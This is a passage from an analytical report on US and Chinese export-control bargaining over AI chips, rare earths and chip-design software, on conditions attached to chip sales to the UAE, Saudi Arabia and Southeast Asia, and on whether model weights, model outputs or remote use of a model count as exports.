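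ZTE paid heavily, but it is hard to identify any concession from China. Washington wanted Beijing to let Qualcomm, an American chip company, buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Beijing let the deadline pass later that month without approving the purchase, and Qualcomm abandoned the deal. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the settlement was a law-enforcement matter separate from trade, which is hard to reconcile with the president's posts. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators removed that provision from the final version.

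### Software for magnets, May to July 2025

By 2025 Beijing had more to bargain with. China produced 91 per cent of the world's refined rare earths for magnets in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Carmakers need the magnets for electric motors, and weapons makers for missiles and aircraft. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

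In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs, and American officials expected Beijing to ease the flow of rare earths too. Beijing issued export licences slowly, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets. China, for its part, complained about new BIS guidance warning companies against using Huawei's AI chips.

In late May BIS sent "is informed" letters requiring Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell most of the world's chip-design software, to get licences for sales to China. The Commerce Department also suspended licences to export engine technology for China's new airliner and restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics. BIS told one exporter that ethane posed an unacceptable risk of military use in China. Officials almost certainly cited security to create controls they could trade away.

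Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. The United States wanted China to issue rare-earth licences faster. China agreed, and BIS withdrew the software letters on 2 July, about five weeks after sending them. According to Chinese customs data, magnet exports to the United States were more than seven times as high in June as in May.

This worked as an exchange. Both sides could reverse what they had done, and neither gave up anything lasting. But China kept its licence requirement, so the United States mostly regained access it had before April.

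### The H20 and the 15 per cent

In its April 2025 letter restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, BIS gave a security reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the chips had been part of the deal on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip", although he had told senators in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

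If Lutnick was right, the US may have allowed sales of both the software and the H20 in exchange for the same magnets, and outsiders can't tell what it got for each concession.

Nvidia got its first licences in August, after agreeing to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated it down to 15.

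By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. Chinese officials asked companies why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, and regulators questioned Nvidia about security. Lutnick had made matters worse by saying on television that the United States would sell China only its fourth-best chips, to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, of which a 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million.

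### The H200 and the 25 per cent

In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the much more powerful H200 to China, for a charge of 25 per cent. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively", but neither government announced any Chinese concession in return. Nvidia paid for the change, so it is a poor example of bargaining with China, though its defenders often describe it as one.

Beijing again held its companies back from buying. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted, and later that Beijing had approved some purchases by large technology companies. In July 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, American officials were still calling shipments "minimal".

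Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales, or it may have been holding out for better chips. Either way, the Chinese government valued permission to buy H200s less than Washington had assumed. Chinese companies, which weren't negotiating, might have valued it more.

### Whether the government can charge for an export licence

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court used this clause in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* to strike down a harbour charge on exports. The government called it a fee for using the ports, but it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services an exporter used. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue looks similar. ECRA also prohibits charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

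In August 2025 the White House said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details of the H20 arrangement. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put it into effect. Nvidia had been waiting for licences and got them only after it agreed to pay. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of the arrangement, that the payment was a contract and not a tax because Nvidia had agreed to it.

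The government found a better legal basis for its charge on the H200. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centres are exempt. An H200 going from Taiwan to China has to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects the tariff when the chip enters the country. On this view, the charge is an import duty, which the Constitution allows, and is separate from the licence application.

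Critics reply that a chip brought into the country only to be sent out again is an export, and that the tariff taxes it because it is being exported. A court might agree if someone sued. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it would be challenging the arrangement that lets it sell the chips.

### China copies the American rules

China has had a general export control law since December 2020, with licences and control lists much like America's. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and warned companies in other countries not to pass them on.

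On 9 October 2025, ten days after the US affiliates rule took effect, China's commerce ministry went much further:

| | American rule | China's rule of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content in foreign-made goods | Controlled US content above 25 per cent of the value, for most destinations | Controlled Chinese rare earths worth 0.1 per cent or more, in listed goods such as magnets |
| Technology used abroad | Foreign direct product rule | Covers rare-earth goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology |
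| Subsidiaries | Restrictions extend to firms that listed companies own 50 per cent or more of | Refusal in principle for firms that listed companies own 50 per cent or more of |
| Advanced chips | Limits on supplies for Chinese factories at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better | Case-by-case review for rare earths used to make chips at 14 nanometres or better |

Under the 0.1 per cent threshold, a German factory would have needed a Chinese licence to export a $1,000 magnet if it contained $1 worth of controlled Chinese material. Beijing planned to apply the rules on foreign-made goods from 1 December.

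China's foreign ministry has long complained about American "long-arm jurisdiction", though China's own October rules claimed the same kind of jurisdiction. The ministry used the phrase again in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

### The Busan truce

Trump responded to China's October rules by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. Washington suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November, six weeks after it took effect. China suspended its October rules before the parts on foreign-made goods took effect, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. Both sides also reduced or paused tariffs, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

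On export controls, the truce largely returned the two countries to where they had been in September. Washington gave up a rule that it said it needed to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries, in return for relief from a Chinese rule introduced after BIS issued its own.

China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. A year later Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund think tank in Washington, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements remained, along with a ban on exports to American military users. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* was therefore too optimistic in saying that China was "effectively"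 removing controls that dated back to 2023.

In early November 2026 Bessent urged China to implement its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior American official told The National that some people in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered", particularly on critical minerals.

### What happened when the year ended

The truce did not lapse. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), the two governments had agreed in September 2026 to extend it to 10 January 2027. They put most of the extension into effect on 9 November:

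- The United States kept the affiliates rule on hold, suspended action against China's shipping industry and extended 178 tariff exclusions for Chinese goods.
- China kept its October 2025 rules on hold, along with a 24 per cent tariff on American goods (a 10 per cent tariff remains) and special port fees. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, adds that it also suspended export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against 11 other companies.

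China's separate ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to return at the end of November. On 24 November Beijing suspended it until 27 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice postponing the American rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no security reason for the delay. BIS had received public comments on the rule but didn't consider them in deciding on the extension. This is strong evidence that when the rule applies depends on the negotiating calendar, not on any change in the risk from Chinese subsidiaries.

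### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

BIS released its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes technology measures against Beijing before such meetings, so the rule could have been an opening bid.

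But domestic politics explains the timing better. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed (he has since been reinstated, according to National Law Review). Bessent was publicly blaming the Commerce Department for inaction and, according to a Politico report cited by Global Times, pushed the rule through. Neither government has announced any offer to trade the rule away.

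Trump explained the delay over Megaspeed by saying that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). This is the best evidence that the truce had been holding back controls that other officials wanted for security reasons. BIS's long pause in adding companies to the Entity List, from October 2025 until four days after the Shenzhen meeting, fits the same explanation.

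China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the chip rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later, China's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The following week, Beijing extended the suspension of its mineral ban instead of letting the ban return.

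Lutnick's apparent fear looks exaggerated so far, though China could still retaliate. Each side now has a reason to wait. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China wants to stop the spiral of new controls and that bringing back its rare-earth curbs would wreck the truce.

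### The case for bargaining and the case against

Supporters of bargaining argue that China can stop American car and weapons factories within weeks by withholding rare earths, while new mines and refineries take years to build. They consider suspending a few export controls a good trade if it keeps rare earth magnets coming in the meantime. Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI when the H20 decision was made, added that selling China weaker chips keeps its developers on Nvidia's software and takes customers away from Huawei. In their view, the United States gives up little by licensing the H20 and may even benefit.

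Opponents answer that a security control loses its force once the government will relax it for money or concessions. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and 19 others wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 that the H20 reversal was a "strategic misstep". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that taking a share of Nvidia's revenue gives the government an incentive to approve sales it should refuse. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said the arrangement signaled to allies and China that American security principles were negotiable for a fee. Chinese commentators quoted by Ma complain instead that Washington keeps creating new restrictions to use as leverage.

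The supporters are right about the summer of 2025. Withholding software and ethane for a few weeks got China to resume magnet exports, and the US gave up almost nothing by allowing those sales again. Their argument is much weaker for chips. Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, and for neither did it get an identifiable Chinese concession that it couldn't have got for the software alone. Selling weaker chips to hold back Huawei also works only if Chinese companies buy them, and Beijing mostly prevented that.

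Bargaining also encourages new controls, which its supporters tend not to mention. Beijing answered the affiliates rule with a broader rule of its own, and Washington then made concessions to have that rule suspended. Both governments can now see that writing a new control before a summit gives them something to trade there.

Some senators want to limit the president's freedom to make these deals. One proposal would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, according to the Associated Press. Such a law would make a refusal to sell more believable, much as section 1245 did for Turkey's F-35s, because Beijing would know that the president couldn't simply trade it away. It would also leave him with less to offer the next time China restricts magnet exports.

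## Chip access as a condition for other countries

The United States can attach conditions to the sale of its chips because most countries have nothing like China's rare earths to withhold in response. They also can't buy comparable chips elsewhere in large numbers, since Huawei doesn't make enough even for China. Washington has pressed governments and companies that are not the target of its controls to drop Chinese suppliers, invest in the United States and check who uses their data centres.

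### G42 and Huawei

In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that it now needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to some customers in the Middle East. Two months later BIS added the requirement to its chip rule and applied it to all of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Officials were particularly worried about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance.

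G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and who could use the technology.

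This is unusually clear evidence that chip controls changed a foreign company's behaviour, because its chief executive gave the reason himself. But the change was limited to G42, and the UAE's telecoms operators kept using Huawei equipment.

### The 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump visited both countries in May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, to be built by G42. According to Reuters, the preliminary terms let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE has since reaffirmed that commitment.

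In the same week Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced an order for 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which still needed US export licences. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025, when the Saudi crown prince visited Washington and raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then approved exports to Humain and G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's allocation was about a third of the yearly quota reported in May.

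Deliveries are harder to follow than approvals, because ECRA keeps licence information confidential and a licence permits a shipment without showing that it took place. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. OpenAI and G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026, 4 per cent of its intended size. The public figures therefore show large approvals and some deliveries, but nothing close to half a million chips a year.

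Since July 2026, the UAE's most favoured buyers have needed no licence for AI chips. BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) exempted UAE government agencies, eight American companies (including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and their subsidiaries, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42. State-owned corporations don't count as government agencies.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To stay approved, they must by then either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for approval again, and BIS will judge them on their compliance record and on American security and foreign policy interests. G42 faces this requirement two years after giving up Huawei. According to The Legal 500, even approved buyers remain subject to the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

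BIS justified the special treatment by citing the UAE's safeguards against diversion, its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. The UAE joined country group A:5. The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* reports that the UAE is the group's only member outside the multilateral export control regimes.

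There may also have been private reasons. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, days before Trump's inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. World Liberty denied any connection with the chip decisions. Because a war, a trillion dollars and possibly a family business were involved, other countries can't assume that similar promises would get them similar terms.

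### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had wanted one system for the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18, including the UK, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | National cap for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
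| Embargoed | Country group D:5 and Macau | Applications normally refused |

The rule also included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP over the three years. At 15,800 TPP for an H100, that comes to:

**790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s**

For comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024.

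Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per customer each year, didn't count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The largest exceptions were for operators that BIS had approved:

- An approved company headquartered in the United States or a close partner country could build data centres throughout the middle group without using up any country's cap. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
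- An approved company headquartered in the middle group could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.

So a country in the middle group could host far more than 50,000 H100s, but mostly through companies that accepted American security conditions. The cap mattered most to a government or local company that wanted to own chips without accepting those conditions.

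Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the closest partners. On the day the White House announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They also complained that the rule treated members of the EU's single market differently. A cloud company in Germany could have bought unlimited chips, while a competitor in Poland would have faced a cap. Poland's government protested, and outsiders could not easily tell why Spain had qualified and Portugal had not.

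American companies objected too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to China if they couldn't count on American supply. They were unlikely to do so quickly, but he had a better point about confidence, because a government planning a data centre needs to know it can still buy chips in five years.

The rule's defenders saw the caps as a reason for countries to improve their security, and expected few countries to reach the caps soon. But the rule did not list steps Poland could take to join the top group. An agreement with Washington would have doubled Poland's cap but still left it below Germany, so lobbying against the rule made more sense.

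BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying and while Trump was in the Gulf. The announcement also left doubt about whether older controls on Chinese companies' foreign sites still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the resulting opening lasted about a year, and it is unclear how many chips went through it. BIS formally removed the rule in November 2026.

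### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, to promote exports rather than cap them. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers, made up of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The packages must still comply with export controls.

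The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, but a buyer can become dependent on American companies instead. Suppose a health ministry buys a complete package. Its programmers learn Nvidia's software, its records go into an American company's cloud, and its hospitals build their systems around an American model. If the ministry later wants a Chinese or French supplier for one part, it may have to rebuild the others. It also needs American approval for new chips if the US requires a licence to export them to its country.

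The ministry therefore has the most bargaining power before it signs. If it bought only the chips, it could run any open-weight model on them, including a Chinese one. A package from Huawei would make it dependent on the Chinese government instead. A buyer that wants independence is better off with parts it can replace separately, even if assembling them costs more.

### Licences for five more countries

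The Bureau of Industry and Security returned to country-wide licensing in November 2026, but only for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States or with an American parent don't need a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. National Law Review lists the required contents, which include the buyer's ultimate parent, the destination, the product and the quantity. The first reports were due on 1 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

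For everyone else, BIS decides case by case, weighing how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances of approval therefore depend partly on what Malaysian officials do. This dependence gives companies in all five countries a reason to press their governments to cooperate.

The five countries now face a stricter review policy than some countries that are less close to Washington. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the policies for the older destinations, which produce this comparison:

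| Buyer of advanced AI chips | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approved buyer in the UAE | No | |
| Other buyer in the UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Local company in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| American company in Singapore | No, if the supplier reports the sale | |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes | Case by case |

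The UAE's licence requirement dates in practice from 2023, although Holland & Knight describes it as new. Moving the UAE into group A:5 in July 2026 would have ended the requirement, so BIS kept it in force. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that, for the most powerful chips, BIS did this through a statement about enforcement and didn't change the regulation, which still contained the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. When BIS deleted the worldwide requirement in November, it had to add new wording that named the UAE separately to preserve the existing obligation.

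The exemption for American companies gives them a large advantage. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said those hit would include telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects in Singapore that want their own chips. Customers renting from an American cloud provider would be less affected. He expected new projects to be delayed by months because lenders won't commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. Like the AI Exports Program, the exemption pushes countries towards computing that American companies run.

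BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. Besides import restrictions and new licence requirements, it may downgrade a country's status in the export control system, put foreign companies or people involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them. Kevin Chen, an analyst at a Singapore research institute, argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that the measure reflects security concerns and isn't meant to make Singapore adopt policies friendlier to American business. That seems right about the motive, but BIS is still using chips to influence how these governments police their data centres.

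### How governments responded

Within a day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there, though it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He said the government knew exactly how advanced chips inside the country were deployed. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there.

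Most of the chips bought through Singaporean companies never enter Singapore, so inspecting data centres there won't reveal where the chips went. The police can still investigate the companies for false declarations. Days before the rule, Singapore had complained that American authorities gave it little help with its investigation of Megaspeed and others.

The offer pleased the US government. The Business Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the US wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and that trustworthy buyers would keep their access. But Singapore is still on the list of five.

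Malaysia also agreed to comply. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules, and promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but it doesn't require a licence to import them. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, and he asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

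Indonesia was more reserved. Its government told CNA that it was reviewing the measure with industry and was open to "technical dialogue" about how it would apply (*US AI chip export curbs*).

### When a third country complies

The UAE once refused a US request much like the one G42 accepted. The US wanted Huawei removed from the UAE's 5G networks before it delivered F-35 fighters. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on the whole $23 billion arms package and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. G42 had no comparable alternative to Nvidia. It also had to replace only its own equipment, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a national phone network, and it received Microsoft's investment soon afterwards.

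The lack of another chip supplier probably matters most. It explains why Malaysia and Singapore cooperated within days of a rule they hadn't been asked to approve, while the Netherlands, which makes machines the US can't replace, has resisted for years. The US advantage would shrink if Huawei had chips to spare for export.

Compliance also depends on whether a government knows what Washington wants and can deliver it. G42 could remove Huawei servers and sell its shares in ByteDance, and American officials could check that it had. Compliance is harder for Malaysia, because its regulations don't require data centres to disclose their users and the government doesn't expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

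So far Malaysia's cooperation has cost it little. In the worst case estimated by the bank CIMB, the American curbs would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that people in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some of that is ordinary computing that the American rule doesn't cover. For the rest, Malaysia may have to choose in February 2027 between helping BIS enforce the licence deadline and protecting some of its data centres' biggest customers.

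## When using software or an AI model counts as an export

BIS can stop a Malaysian company from getting an AI chip because someone has to ship the chip. But the same company can use an American AI model by sending a question over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back an answer, so nothing has to be shipped.

Whether export law covers this depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates the model's weights, its answers, and the use of a model that stays on its owner's servers. BIS's definitions and past advice treat them differently:

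| What a foreign person gets | If the person is abroad | If the person is in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a closed model's weights | Export | Probably a deemed export |
| An answer containing unpublished technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Use of a model on its owner's US servers | No export | No deemed export |
| A copy of openly published weights | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

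An export doesn't always need a licence.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The government had a similar dispute over encryption software, which was on the Munitions List until 1996, so posting a program online could count as exporting a weapon without a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment let him publish it without one.

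In April 1996 a federal judge agreed with Bernstein that source code is speech. That November President Clinton moved most encryption software from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). In his order, he tried to get around Bernstein's argument by declaring that officials controlled the software for what it did, whatever information it contained. The judge later ruled against the licence requirement under both departments' rules.

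An appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999, but then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened because the government loosened the rules in January 2000. The new rules let people post encryption source code if they notified officials, and let companies sell most encryption products to private buyers abroad after a one-time review.

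Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government can still regulate it for a good enough reason. The courts didn't settle whether object code is speech. That matters for AI because model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read, resemble object code more than source code. The disputes were about who could have a copy of a program, so the courts also had no reason to consider someone using a program on another person's computer.

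The current rules still reflect some of this history. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, making certain encryption software available for people abroad to download is an export unless the website takes precautions, such as checking visitors' internet addresses. BIS wrote this broader definition only for encryption, which suggests that making other software available is not an export by itself.

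### Computing as a service

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS (2009) answered that it was a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality, and it was not the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines. It would be exporting only if it also sent them something controlled, such as software or unpublished manuals.

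In a second opinion in January 2011, BIS advised that a cloud company doesn't need deemed export licences for the foreign administrators who maintain its systems, even if they might see customers' data.

The third opinion addresses the situation closest to AI. A company asked about programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them, including encryption products that needed a licence for export to many foreign governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software was being exported, so there was no basis for requiring a licence. A foreign ministry could therefore use a program on an American server even if downloading it would have required a licence. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that the ministry would be using the program exactly as if it were on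 its own hard drive. DeButts (2014) thought the three opinions completed the guidance for companies selling online software abroad.

BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts the company had described, and it can change its position. But cloud companies have based their compliance on this advice for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

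The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does control some services. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) lists two kinds, Americans' help with certain weapons and work on items involved in an export violation. An American company needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly help someone develop missiles in a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS has since extended the controls to some support for foreign military intelligence.

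An AI developer that knows a customer in China is designing a missile with its model needs a licence to keep serving that customer, even if use of the model isn't an export. This requirement is probably BIS's strongest basis for controlling use, but it depends on what the customer is doing, so it wouldn't justify cutting off a hospital.

### The weights

Sending a closed model's weights abroad is an export, like sending any other unpublished file. If a foreign engineer opens the file in California, whether that is a deemed export depends on whether the weights count as technology, because deemed exports don't include object code. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and BIS also treated them as technology when it wrote a control for them. A developer could argue that they are closer to object code, since a computer runs them and no engineer can read them.

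The engineer also has to actually access the weights. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a "release" happens only when someone actually reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, and that "theoretical or potential access" isn't enough. A foreign employee therefore hasn't received the weights just by having an account on the network where they are stored.

BIS created its control on weights, ECCN 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes it as the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month:

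**10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days**

Training GPT-4 took far less computing than the threshold, while training Grok 4 took about five times the threshold. BIS left out open-weight models. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open ones, since restricting a model makes little sense if anyone can download a better one.

BIS also wrote a product rule for weights made abroad. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a large enough closed model on H100s, the model's weights would be subject to the EAR wherever they went, even if no American had worked on them. Fine-tuning the model or compressing its weights wouldn't change that. The entry covered only the weights, so it didn't stop anyone from using a model over the internet.

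BIS never enforced this control, and it removed the entry and its product rule with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Rozenshtein is therefore wrong that President Trump rescinded the Diffusion Rule as soon as he took office. The entry, which covered the weights of large closed models, was still in the published regulations when BIS sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

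The control list now has no entry for model weights, so closed weights are presumably EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the export rules but not on the list. An American developer therefore needs a licence to send China an H100 but apparently not to send it the weights of a leading model, unless the recipient or use is prohibited or BIS has told the developer that it needs one. Nobody has really tested this, because developers have kept their best weights at home for commercial reasons.

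### Openly released weights

Software is not subject to the EAR if its owner has made it available to the public, such as by posting it on a public website, without restricting further distribution. When BIS wrote the current definition in 2016, one commenter called this a loophole, but BIS confirmed that published software is exempt. A company can therefore remove its own model from export controls by publishing the weights, so BIS has more power over closed-weight models than open-weight ones.

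The scope of the exclusion is unclear in some places. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction on distribution, but some open-weight licences forbid certain users or uses, and BIS hasn't explained whether those restrictions matter. BIS also agreed that its definition doesn't address someone posting material that belongs to somebody else, such as stolen weights. It left such cases to other laws.

Published software is generally exempt from export controls, but BIS already makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that tell a machine how to make a gun. It could try to add an exception for model weights, but the developer could then argue, as Bernstein did, that it has a right to publish them.

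A closed model doesn't qualify for this exclusion merely because many people use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exclusion, but the argument is weak because Fable's users received its answers and Anthropic didn't publish the model itself.

### The answers

The EAR define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development, production or use of an item. Rozenshtein suggests this arguably covers some AI model output. If a model in Virginia sends a user in Shanghai unpublished instructions for building part of an advanced etching machine, controlled technology has left the country, much as if an engineer had emailed it. BIS allowed for this possibility in its 2014 opinion, warning that "there may be export of technology" even when nobody exports software.

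BIS doesn't treat cloud companies as exporters of the data their customers produce, but an AI developer would have a weaker argument for the same treatment. In the 2009 opinion, the customer supplied the data and the provider's machines only processed it, whereas a chatbot's customer may supply one sentence while the developer's model supplies everything that makes the answer useful.

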